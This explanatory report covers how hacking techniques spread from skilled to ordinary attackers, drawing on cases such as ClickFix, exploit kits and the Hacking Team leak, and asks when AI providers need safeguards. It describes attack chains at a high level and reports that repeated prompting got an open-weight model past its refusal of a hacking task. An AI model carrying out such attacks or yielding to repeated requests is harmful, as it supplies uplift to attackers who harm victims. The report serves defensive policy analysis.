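# How Hacking Techniques Spread from Skilled to Ordinary Attackers, and When AI Providers Should Deploy Safeguards

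## Attackers, their techniques and the safeguards of AI providers

Tradecraft is the set of tools, techniques and working habits that an attacker uses to break into computer networks, stay hidden and reach a goal. It often spreads from skilled attackers to ordinary criminals. An intelligence agency, a company that sells spyware or an unusually able criminal group develops a new technique and for a while is the only one to have it. In many cases, less skilled attackers who could not have devised the technique later buy, rent or copy it. The delay varies a great deal, and some techniques have never spread.

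A capable AI model can supply some of the skill that an attacker lacks. The companies that develop these models can limit this with safeguards (measures against misuse), but safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, so a company has to decide when it needs them. How fast earlier hacking techniques spread to ordinary attackers is one of the few guides available for that decision.

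### One intrusion, from email to extortion

South Staffordshire Water supplies about 1.6 million people in the English Midlands and around Cambridge. On 11 September 2020, an attacker got into its parent group's network with a phishing email, a message written to trick its reader. The recipient opened the attachment, which installed malware (malicious software), including a program that gave the attacker remote access to the machine. No one has found any activity by the attacker during the next twenty months. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described the rest of the attack in its *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026).

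On 17 May 2022 the attacker began lateral movement (going from one machine to the next inside a network), and by early August had reached twenty devices. The attacker had taken over a domain administrator account, which has the highest level of access, and did much of this by logging in to other machines with it, which required no sophisticated software.

South Staffordshire Plc noticed the intrusion on 15 July, only because its systems had slowed down. Eleven days later it found a ransom note that the attacker had tried and failed to send to staff. Between August and November, about 4.1 terabytes of stolen files appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach. The files held personal details of 633,887 people, including some customers' bank account numbers. The ICO's *Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc* (2026) lists the failings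 behind the £963,900 penalty, including that the company was monitoring only 5% of its IT environment.

The attacker also used a software flaw. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that an attacker can use, an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it, and a patch is the maker's fix. Two of the servers that controlled log-ins at South Staffordshire lacked the patch for ZeroLogon, a flaw that lets an intruder gain higher privileges very quickly. ZeroLogon had been public since August 2020, 21 months before the attacker started to move. The ICO found that the attacker exploited ZeroLogon after getting in another way.

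ZeroLogon would have been a zero-day if the attacker had used it before a fix existed. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, says in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that a zero-day becomes a "known" flaw on the day the vendor issues a fix. After that, an attacker depends on finding systems whose owners have not installed the fix, and there are usually many.

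In December 2021, criminals entered the county clerk's network in Suffolk County, New York, through a flaw in Log4j, a free and widely used piece of software that records what a system is doing. According to RiverheadLOCAL's *Suffolk cyberattack began months earlier than previously disclosed* (2022), they then stole passwords, created administrator accounts and by August 2022 had reached the county's main network and the sheriff's department. On 8 September they locked the county's files with ransomware, malware that encrypts data so that attackers can demand payment for restoring it, and asked for $2.5 million, which the county refused to pay.

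County staff started patching Log4j in December 2021, with fair success. According to Messenger Papers' *County Legislature Issues Final Report on Cyber Attack*, patching would probably have made no difference, because the criminals already had access to the clerk's domain by 19 December. A patch does not remove attackers who have already used the flaw to get in, so the number of days between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation matters a good deal.

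### Who the attackers are

State agencies have the most money and patience. They spy, and some prepare to disrupt other countries' services. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, summarises a lecture by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. He said the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% of them had links to states. That share applies only to these incidents and not to cybercrime generally, where most victims are of no interest to a foreign government.

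Commercial spyware vendors make money by developing ways into phones and computers and selling them to governments, which choose the targets. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) ranks these companies alongside organised criminal groups and moderately capable states, as skilled attackers with some limits on resources. Organised criminals also want money, which they usually get through theft and extortion.

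The lowest level of the ranking includes opportunistic criminals, the less skilled hackers for hire, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. NCSC describes them as novices with few resources and opportunistic intent. The same document's forecasts of how much AI would help each level ran only to 2025 and are out of date, but the ranking is still useful.

To study how techniques spread, it helps to divide the attackers in these groups into sophisticated and commodity actors. Sophisticated actors, usually state agencies, spyware vendors or top criminal groups, can develop new techniques. Commodity actors rely on widely available tools and methods that others made. A government that buys spyware fits neither class, because it did not develop the spyware but has a tool that few others can get. Sophisticated actors also routinely use commodity tools, because a new technique is expensive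 and using it risks revealing it.

The distinction is about who can create a technique, and it is a poor guide to who can do damage. The criminals who attacked Suffolk County got in through a flaw that administrators were already patching, so they did not need to invent a way in, whether or not they could have. The attack still cost the county an estimated $25 million and took its main website down for five months.

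Some statistical evidence also supports this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The evidence is limited because Anthropic did its own scoring, included only attackers it had caught and could describe in detail, and measured concern more than harm done. Still, the correlation would probably be stronger if skill were what made attackers dangerous.

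The time to worry about a technique is therefore often when it reaches people who will use it on anyone, not when it is invented. Horne made a similar point about AI in November 2026. He expected a surge in incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). When he gave the warning, experts had seen a sharp rise in discovered flaws but not yet in exploited ones.

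### A common catalogue of techniques

To track how a technique spreads from one group to another, observers need a way to recognise it as the same technique. Most of the industry uses MITRE ATT&CK for this, a free catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE originally needed a list of what intruders do so that it could test how well defenders detected an intruder already inside a Windows network. The first list covered "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for well-resourced groups, often states, that stay in a network for a long time.

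The catalogue describes attacks at different levels of detail. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, a technique is the way of achieving it, and a procedure is the specific form it took in a real case. In the South Staffordshire intrusion, one tactic was lateral movement. The technique was logging in to other machines through a remote-access service, and the procedure was doing so with a stolen domain administrator account over Windows' own remote desktop function. Whether something has spread depends greatly on the level being considered. Nearly every attacker uses phishing, so as a technique it finished spreading long ago, but a particular way of doing it may be unique to one group.

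The current version dates from 13 October 2026. For company networks, it lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 178 groups of attackers, according to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Studies from before the spring of 2026 list 14 tactics. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) added one by splitting "defense evasion" into a tactic for hiding and a tactic for disabling defences.

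ATT&CK is biased as a historical record because MITRE draws mainly on public reports of incidents. A technique usually enters the catalogue after somebody has caught it and written about it, and a state agency may have used it secretly for years by then. MITRE also includes some techniques that only researchers have demonstrated, because new ones "often get used in the wild quickly". That reason is itself slight evidence that techniques spread quickly from researchers to attackers.

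Another gap in the catalogue was that it had no entry for the behaviour that set the most dangerous attacker apart, which was having a model link the stages of an attack and choose the next step itself. Guru and colleagues could fit all 13,873 malicious actions in their data into the catalogue's categories, but that attacker's list of techniques looked much like those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. The October version of the catalogue adds techniques that involve AI.

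### Agents, scaffolds and weights

An AI agent links stages together. It is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by running tools and reacting to the results. A chatbot asked how to find weak machines on a network describes a method, whereas an agent runs the scan, reads the results and picks the next step, and may continue for hours. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, which is the code and tools that pass its commands to a computer and return the output. Anyone who can program can build one, and Guru and colleagues expect the quality of the scaffold to become the main difference between attackers who use AI.

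A developer's control over a model depends on whether it publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service or an approved partner's. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several benefits of open weights: users can host the model privately without sending data back to the developer, adapt it freely, and do research that is impossible without the weights. But once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, even if the model turns out to be good at carrying out attacks.

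### What a provider can do about misuse

The safeguards in use differ mainly in whether they act on the model itself, on each request, or on the person making the request. The table shows what happens to each type when the model's weights are public.

| Safeguard | What the provider does | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Stays in the model, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily |
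| Monitoring | Watches use of the service for signs of an attack | Does not reach private copies |
| Automatic blocking | Runs classifiers, programs that sort requests, and stops forbidden ones at once | Does not reach private copies |
| Account bans | Cuts off users whom it catches | Has no effect on someone running a private copy |
| Identity checks | Opens sensitive functions only to people who prove who they are | Has no effect on someone running a private copy |
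| Restricted release | Gives the model only to chosen organisations | Ends with publication |
| Repair and withdrawal | Improves weak safeguards, or takes the model offline | Leaves existing copies as they were |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor and ban its customers. But an attacker can avoid this by running the model elsewhere, which is why AISI says that such measures "cannot be universally applied". Refusal training is the only safeguard in the table that is built into the weights, and it is weak. When AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times, without altering the model.

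The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on the developer's decisions before release about what to train it on, how to test it and whether to publish it at all. AISI thinks that several such measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. The developer of a closed model can also correct mistakes after release, but this advantage is limited because a ban, for example, comes only after the attacker has had some use of the model.

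Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders, because many requests are dual-use, meaning that a defender and an attacker might both make them. For example, a careful administrator and an intruder would both ask to scan a network for ZeroLogon. If a provider blocks that request for everyone, some defenders will lose help with a check they need. The ICO faulted South Staffordshire for inadequate management of flaws, and the company could not produce a single scan of its own network from the twenty months before the attacker began to move. Providers want to reduce uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. Uplift depends partly on what else the attacker could use, so blocking a request on a closed model achieves less once attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model.

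A safeguard can come too late, when the ability is already widespread, or too soon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks entrenching ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm. By AISI's measurements, open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, and AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare. If techniques and abilities spread from a few attackers to many at a predictable pace, a provider could estimate when access will become widespread and work backwards to the date by which its safeguards must be ready.

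## What it means for a technique to spread, and how the delay is measured

To work backwards from the day a technique becomes widespread, a provider first has to decide what counts as spread. Four dates describe most cases:

1. First use: a sophisticated actor uses the technique in a real attack.
2. Availability: other attackers can get it, because someone has sold, leaked or published it, or described it well enough to copy.
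3. First commodity use: a commodity actor uses it for the first time.
4. Widespread use: it has become an ordinary part of commodity attacks.

The diffusion lag is the time between a technique's first known use and its first known commodity use. It is useful to split the lag at the availability date, because different factors determine the length of each part. Before that date, the delay depends on how well the inventors keep the technique secret and how soon a defender catches them. Afterwards, it depends on how hard the technique is to copy and whether ordinary criminals want it. If they don't, a technique can be public for decades and still have no diffusion lag to measure.

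A technique counts as widespread once it reaches a threshold, such as appearing in a tenth of the incidents that a security company handles in a year. Any threshold is arbitrary, but comparing techniques requires using the same one for all of them.

### Tools, methods and skill

A technique can spread as a finished tool, as a method, or as the skill to adapt either one. An attacker can use a finished tool immediately, but it may stop working once defenders learn to recognise it or the software's maker fixes the flaw it exploits. Attackers who understand the method can build a new tool when the old one fails. The skill to do that takes practice and is probably the slowest to pass on. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks similarly distinguishes the spread of particular capabilities from the spread of tactics.

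Attacker groups seem to share techniques more than software. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) found that, of the 152 groups in the April 2024 version of ATT&CK, 73% used some software that no other group used, but only 34% used a technique that no other group used. Part of the difference is probably because ATT&CK lists software by name but sorts techniques into broad categories.

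Many criminals get by without much skill. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how hacking tools that were hard to use created a trade in customer support. Sellers then found it more profitable to offer the tool and the support together as a service. The paper also examines how criminals use AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. AI coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. These findings date from March 2026, and models have improved a good deal since.

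Renting a tool counts as commodity use even if the group renting it could not have built it, because the victims suffer the same attack whoever wrote the tool. But the group has gained only the tool, not the ability to build it, so it may be unable to continue if the police arrest the seller. This makes the spread of a tool easier to reverse than the spread of a method.

### Things that look like diffusion

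Two groups can use the same flaw without either having learned of it from the other. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for just over two years before a Google researcher and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently within a few days of each other. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), which gives this example, checked more than 2,600 flaws for duplicate reports and found that at least two independent parties had discovered 12.7% of the flaws. For the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

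Flaws that their finders keep secret may behave differently. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes an estimate from the research institute RAND that 6.9 years pass on average between a zero-day's private discovery and its public disclosure. The chance that somebody else finds it is about 5.7% a year. If that rate held for all 6.9 years, somebody else would find about a third of such flaws before disclosure.

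Rediscovery is not diffusion, because nothing passes from one group to the other. An incident report may not show which one occurred, but the attackers' code sometimes does. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) describes published exploits for two similar flaws in Internet Explorer. One was essentially a rearrangement of the other with different variable names, which is strong evidence of copying. The distinction matters for safeguards because keeping a tool secret slows copying but not rediscovery. An AI model that makes flaws easier to find would speed up rediscovery even if no tool leaked.

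Another measure, time-to-exploit, runs from a flaw's disclosure or fix to its first known exploitation by anyone. It is negative if exploitation came first. If a spy agency is the first to exploit a flaw, the count ends with that attack, even if ordinary criminals don't exploit the flaw until two years later or never do.

A technique can also spread without causing more attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) provides the best evidence. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that were revealed to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws that were first reported to the software's maker or security companies. Full disclosure brought the first attack forward and made attacks spread faster and further among potential targets, but the total volume of attacks stayed about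 the same. In the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner, which they take as a sign that defenders also reacted faster. The study can't be used to measure a diffusion lag, because the alerts don't show whether an attack came from a state agency or a petty criminal.

The number of attacks can also multiply without any new group adopting the technique, for example when one gang automates its work.

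### ClickFix, a trick that spread from criminals to states

Techniques also spread from less skilled attackers to more skilled ones. In a ClickFix attack, a web page or email shows the victim a fake error message or security check, with instructions to copy and run a command that infects their computer. According to Proofpoint's *Around the World in 90 Days*, criminals were using ClickFix by early March 2024. The earliest known users included an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others.

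The first known state use of ClickFix came on 17 October 2024, when Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, saw the Russian group APT28 try it. An Iranian group sent ClickFix emails to at least 39 organisations in November, and a suspected Russian group sent ten such emails to people at two organisations in December. A North Korean group used ClickFix against a few think tanks in January and February 2025. The technique took about seven and a half months to pass from criminals to a state group, and groups from three countries had used it within about three months of that first state use.

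ClickFix fits the four dates if "first use" means the first use by anyone, state or not. The first two dates coincide, because a lure only works if the victim sees it, and anyone who sees it can copy it. ClickFix fits less well into the division between sophisticated and commodity actors, because whoever invented it could evidently develop new techniques, but the invention needed no research budget. Hughes and colleagues write that new classes of flaws and exploits rarely if ever come from the criminal underground, which lacks the money and skills for research. But they credit criminals with finding new uses for technology that others developed, and ClickFix is an example.

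Proofpoint, a security company, says that state groups have often copied criminals, which can help them hide who is behind an attack. But a group that copies a technique once has not necessarily adopted it. Most of the state groups ran one ClickFix campaign and went back to their usual methods. Proofpoint first suspected that they were only testing it or that it had worked poorly, but the North Korean group returned to it in April 2025. Before that, four state groups would have counted as adopters if one campaign was enough, and perhaps none if adoption meant regular use. By the summer of 2026, at least one state group was using ClickFix on a larger scale. SC Media's *Russian hackers use fake CAPTCHA to infect Ukrainian targets* (2026) reports that CERT-UA found lures from Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence group, on more than a dozen hacked websites in June and July.

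The date when a technique became widespread depends on the threshold. In 2025, attackers used ClickFix to get in in 47% of the cases where Microsoft's Defender Experts looked at the method of entry, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). If the threshold is a tenth of cases, ClickFix was widespread in 2025 at the latest. If the threshold is becoming criminals' main way of delivering malware, the date could be as late as June 2026, when *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company ReliaQuest had found this.

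### A model of adoption

Marketing researchers have a standard equation for how adoption builds up, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe sales of new consumer goods. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, so that 1 − F is the share still to come. Those who remain adopt at a rate with two parts. The first, p, is independent uptake, for example by a group that reads about a technique and tries it. The second, qF, is imitation, which grows as more groups use the technique and others see it work. Together they give:

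dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

If nobody has adopted at time zero, the solution is:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

When q is larger than p, new adoptions peak at t = ln(q/p) / (p + q).

The values in this example are invented for illustration. Time runs in months from the availability date.

| p (per month) | q (per month) | A tenth have adopted | New adoptions peak | Time between the two |
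|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 2.9 months | 7.1 months | 4.3 months |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.8 months | 5.2 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 2.1 months | 4.5 months | 2.4 months |

Doubling p, as clear published instructions might do, speeds up early adoption most, while doubling q, as a busy market might do, has more effect on the peak. The last column shows how long a defender would have to prepare after noticing the technique when a tenth of its eventual users had it. The average values of p and q for consumer goods are about 0.03 and 0.38 *a year*, so the first row describes a process roughly twelve times as fast as the spread of a typical product.

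The equation is poor at forecasting the spread of hacking techniques because F is a share of *eventual* adopters, and nobody knows how many there will be until adoption ends. If only three groups ever use a technique, F reaches 100% when the third adopts it. So the model can describe how fast a technique spreads if it spreads, but not whether it will.

It also treats adoption as permanent, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham found that attackers abandon attacks that no longer work. Patching is one reason attacks stop working. In Allodi and colleagues' model, the number of machines open to an exploit shrinks as N(t) = Nθe^(−λt), where N is the number of machines, θ the share with the flaw at the start and λ the rate of patching. They cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months. If it takes exactly six, only about one in fifteen of the initially vulnerable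 machines would still be open to attack by month 7.1, when adoption peaks in the first row of the table, and most latecomers would have little reason to adopt the exploit. ClickFix has no such patch, because it exploits people's trust rather than a software flaw.

The equation also leaves out cost. Allodi and colleagues argue that a new exploit is expensive to develop and cheap to keep using, so attackers who target large numbers of ordinary machines put off developing another until the current one stops being profitable. They tested this on two million attack signatures from the security firm Symantec. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. They concede another possible explanation, that very few people can write exploits. Either way, ordinary attackers can ignore a technique for years after it becomes available.

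Hughes and colleagues prefer a six-stage model that other researchers developed for cybercrime. A new criminal use of technology needs the right preconditions, a way past barriers such as a lack of skill, and a way to grow. Growth can then stall at bottlenecks. It also depends on defenders being absent or ineffective, and it ends when criminals are competing for the same resources. This model can account for arrests and for the many experiments that fail early, but it is much harder to quantify.

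### Why the known dates are unreliable

The secrecy that delays a technique's entry into ATT&CK also makes the recorded lag too short. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, a 2025 analysis of 1,509 reports on mostly state-sponsored groups, says their attacks often go undetected for long periods. If an agency used an exploit in secret for three years and criminals copied it six months after its discovery, the recorded lag would be six months, but the true lag would be three and a half years. Defenders can also miss the first commodity use, which makes the recorded lag too long, but that error is probably smaller because criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim about the attack.

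The most skilled attackers are the hardest to detect, so some of their techniques may appear to have started with less careful attackers. If a state group used ClickFix unnoticed before March 2024, then ClickFix is an ordinary case of downward spread, though there is no sign that this happened. By the spring of 2025, Proofpoint had not seen any Chinese state group use ClickFix, and thought the most likely reason was its own limited visibility.

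A technique that one group tried and dropped may never appear in a report, and one that never reached ordinary attackers has no delay to include in an average. A list of well-known cases therefore makes spread look faster and more certain than it is. The data should also include techniques that haven't spread, each with a minimum delay such as "more than eight years so far".

Security companies also choose what to publish, and they tend to write about notorious groups. Saha and colleagues compared the reports behind ATT&CK with those behind Malpedia, a larger catalogue of malware and attackers, and found that only 3.2% of the combined list of links appeared in both. Of the 800 groups in Malpedia, 24% had software of their own, compared with 73% of those in ATT&CK. They attribute the difference to thin reporting on lesser-known groups, and warn that behaviour which looks unique to one group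 may turn up in another as more reports come in. Relying on a small set of reports will therefore make it too easy to conclude that a technique has not spread.

Many techniques have almost no recorded uses that could be dated. ATT&CK linked 388 of its 839 techniques and sub-techniques to no group. In *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), 15 techniques made up a third of all mentions in the threat reports. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) covers campaigns from 2008 to January 2020 and includes only groups with at least one precisely dated campaign, which left 86 groups, 11 of them known from a single source.

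### The missing study

In 2001, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* called for more empirical work on how fast knowledge about attacks spreads. There still seems to be no published study that measures the diffusion lag across many techniques.

Some studies come close to measuring this delay. Schulze and Erdle, in *What Motivates Cyberattacks*, compared the number of disclosed flaws with the number of cyberattacks worldwide from 2000 to 2024. The correlation was modest and was strongest when attacks lagged a year behind flaws, from which they infer that attackers typically take about a year to exploit new ones. But these totals do not follow any single flaw from one attacker to the next, and the lag between them does not show who attacked first. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (2014) measured how quickly researchers and industry responded to new kinds of threat, and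 concluded that systems may lack good protection for at least the first two to three years. The study could not compare the response with the damage done because it found no reliable counts of incidents for each kind of threat.

Estimates of the lag therefore have to come from individual cases, where researchers can at least check each date and judge whether it is likely to be too early or too late.

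## Exploit kits: selling and renting packaged attacks

An exploit kit is a software package that attacks the computers of people who visit a web page. It contains ready-made exploits for browsers and for plug-ins, add-on programs such as Java and Adobe Flash that browsers once needed for interactive content such as games and video. MPack, one of the first kits, dates from 2006, and kits remained a leading way to infect computers for about ten years. They are one of the better-documented cases of hacking techniques spreading, because criminals advertised them on forums and researchers could observe them in use on the web.

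### From a hacked page to an infected computer

The victim only has to open a web page, often on an ordinary website that criminals have hacked, though some criminals buy advertising space instead. Hidden code sends the browser through several other addresses to the server where the kit runs. The kit identifies the browser, its plug-ins and the operating system, selects an exploit that fits, and installs malware if the attack works. It also records each infection so that the criminal using it can see how well the campaign is going. *EKHUNTER*, by Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues, describes this as the most common sequence in the kits it surveyed. The security industry calls this kind of infection a drive-by download.

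A gang working alone would have to write exploits, attract visitors and make money from the infected computers, for example by stealing bank passwords. A kit's author supplied the exploits, so the customer needed only visitors and malware to install.

Customers could also buy visitors. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard et al., 2012), the main study of the trade, describes a service that paid website owners between 80 cents and $3 per thousand visits and sent the visitors to Blackhole, the leading kit of the time. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed that 9% to 14% of attacks succeeded. At that rate, a thousand visits bought for $3 would infect 90 to 140 computers, at two or three cents each, not counting the kit's rent. The screenshots are anecdotal evidence, but the attack would have been very cheap even at a much lower success rate.

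Some partners split the proceeds instead of paying a fee. Zain Qaiser, a British man, placed malicious adverts that led to a later kit, Angler, and shared the profits with an associate known as "J.P. Morgan", according to Police Professional's *Suspected head of prolific cybercrime groups arrested and extradited*. A British court sentenced him to six years and five months in 2019.

### How many criminals used kits

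Grier and colleagues took 77,000 malicious addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service had found in the spring of 2012 and added a public list of addresses known to lead to kits. They visited the listed addresses at regular intervals to collect the malware they delivered. They obtained more than 10,000 distinct programs, ran them on isolated machines and grouped them by behaviour, such as the servers each program contacted and the changes it made to the computer. Analysts then identified the groups and found that the programs belonged to 32 malware families, including password stealers, fake antivirus software and programs that install other criminals' malware for a fee.

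Blackhole was behind 29% of the malicious addresses. Its true share was probably higher, because nearly half of the addresses led straight to a malware file, with no sign of which kit, if any, had sent the victim there. Blackhole also delivered more malware families than any other kit, which suggests that many separate groups were using it. The second most popular kit, Incognito, may have had few customers, because 92% of its domains delivered the same password stealer. The fact that a kit was on sale therefore does not prove that it spread widely.

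The domains that hosted the exploits stayed active for a median of only 2.5 hours, while the hacked pages that led to them had existed for a median of 44 days. Blocking the exploit domains was therefore too slow. The domains that Google flagged tended to last longer than most, and they had typically received traffic for 17 hours before Google flagged them. These durations are estimates because they come from records of internet look-ups, three quarters of them from a single American internet provider.

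A kit cost less than many legitimate business programs. Phoenix cost $400 for use on one domain in November 2009, and by the time of the study its price started at $2,200. Blackhole's developer also rented out servers with the kit already installed, from $50 for the shortest term to $500 for a month, and handled updates and support. Customers who used their own server paid $700 a month, according to SecurityWeek.

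Phoenix became more expensive, but kits in general may have become cheaper. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian criminal forum that took him about six months to get into. Between 2010 and 2017, the price of renting a kit there fell steadily, while the prices of malware packages rose. The rental trend is based on only six kits, but prices would be expected to fall as more sellers compete for customers who can't write exploits.

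### Mostly old flaws

Most exploits in kits targeted flaws that software makers had fixed long before. CRN's *Black Hole, Phoenix Attack Kits Target Older Flaws* reported that the security company Solutionary reviewed 26 kits at the end of 2012 and found that 58% of the flaws they targeted were more than two years old. Kit authors also borrowed from one another. Securelist's *Exploit Kits*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, found that 41% of the flaws appeared in more than one kit, and that Phoenix contained a lot of material from two older kits.

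Allodi's figures differ from Solutionary's because he measured the age of a flaw when its exploit arrived on the forum, whereas Solutionary counted everything in the kits at one moment, including exploits that had been there for years. Among 25 exploits that first appeared on the forum in a kit, the median age of the flaw was 294 days, ranging from one day to almost five years. So a kit typically received an exploit within a year of the flaw's disclosure and kept it for as long as it worked. Exploits sold individually arrived sooner, at a median of 75 days, and some of them later turned up in kits. The age of newly offered exploits on the forum was also falling by about 30% a year.

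Old exploits kept working because people were slow to patch, so kit authors had little reason to pay for newer ones. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues) tracked 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs on 8.4 million computers. In the median case, no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch by the time an exploit came out, and patching half of them took 45 days. The same seems true of today's buyers. IT Brew's *Old vulnerabilities continue to be a blind spot for organizations* (2026) reports that 70% of the exploits requested between January 2023 and January 2026 were for flaws more than two years old.

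### When kits acquired new exploits quickly

Some exploits passed from spies to kits, and we can estimate the diffusion lag from these cases. In November 2011, according to GCVE (2011), a public catalogue of flaws, attackers were exploiting a flaw in how Windows handles fonts. They were using Duqu, spying malware that researchers widely attribute to a state. A year later, *Cool-er Than Blackhole?* (Karmina and Hirvonen, 2012) reported that a kit named Cool had been exploiting the same flaw and that Blackhole had now followed. *CVE-2011-3402 Technical Analysis* (Wolf, 2012) noted that the kit authors had reused Duqu's entire font file instead of writing their own version. The recorded lag is about a year, and the true lag is longer if Duqu's operators used the flaw before anyone caught them.

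The same man turned out to be behind both Cool and Blackhole, and he charged $10,000 a month for Cool. The font exploit therefore reached his highest-paying customers before it reached those who paid $500.

The fastest well-documented case followed a breach at Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published its internal files, which included a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in Flash. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), a post by the security company F-Secure, shows attacks on Flash rising from 6 July. Adobe released a patch on 8 July. By then SecurityWeek had reported the exploit in three kits, one of which, Angler, was using it to install ransomware. By 13 July the exploit was in six kits. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by Security Affairs, called this one of the fastest cases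 on record and suggested that Hacking Team's detailed instructions had helped.

The same files contained an exploit for a second Flash flaw, which researchers did not notice until the night of 10 July. Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered (UPDATED)* (2015) dates the exploit's arrival in Angler to 11 July, Neutrino to 13 July, RIG to 14 July and Magnitude to 15 July. The exploit had been public for more than five days with no known use in a kit, but Angler had it within about a day of researchers noticing it, so finding it among 400 gigabytes of files seems to have taken longer than packaging it.

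These delays are measured from publication, which came after first use. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* lists a report that ties the first flaw to attacks in Korea and Japan on 1 July, and Hacking Team's customers may have been using it for much longer. Ordinary criminals started using the exploit almost as soon as it became available to them.

Kits also shortened the next stage, from first commodity use to widespread use. Blackhole's licence included free updates, so when its author added an exploit, every customer could use it. He eventually had more than 1,000 customers. This differs from the adoption model in the previous section, in which groups take up a technique one at a time.

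### Why kits declined

In October 2013 Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, Dmitry Fedotov, who called himself "Paunch", along with a dozen others. Krebs on Security (2013), a security news site, reported that he had been earning $50,000 a month. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2016. Blackhole disappeared after his arrest, but the trade in exploit kits continued. A partner of his who used the name "J.P. Morgan" had announced a budget of $200,000 for buying exploits. Shortly after news of the arrest broke, he raised it to $450,000 and said he was looking to build a new kit.

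Angler became available for hire in late 2013. At its peak it accounted for 40% of all exploit kit infections and brought in about $34 million a year, according to figures from Britain's National Crime Agency reported by The Record. The US Justice Department later charged Maksim Silnikau, whose aliases included "J.P. Morgan", over a scheme to spread Angler. If he is Fedotov's former partner, as the alias suggests, Fedotov's arrest removed one supplier but left his partner to take over the market. Kaspersky, however, says Angler was originally made for Lurk, a gang that stole from Russian banks.

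Angler was last seen on 7 June 2016 (Cimpanu, 2016), soon after Russian police arrested members of Lurk. The arrests probably explain Angler's disappearance, but they cannot explain the whole decline in exploit kits, because another large kit, Nuclear, had shut down a month earlier. Security Affairs reported that traffic to kits had fallen by about 96% since early April, apart from a spike at Neutrino and RIG.

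This time the successor kits did not match the ones they replaced. In early 2018 researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that RIG and another kit, Sundown, were using fewer flaws and adding new ones less often. The three flaws that attackers used most dated from 2014 to 2016, and one was the second Flash flaw from the Hacking Team files. Kits were still common. According to Vulners, which carries the findings, 1,284 of the 1,583 malicious links Unit 42 found in emails involved kits. Kits still exist, and a modern one called Coruna attacks iPhones.

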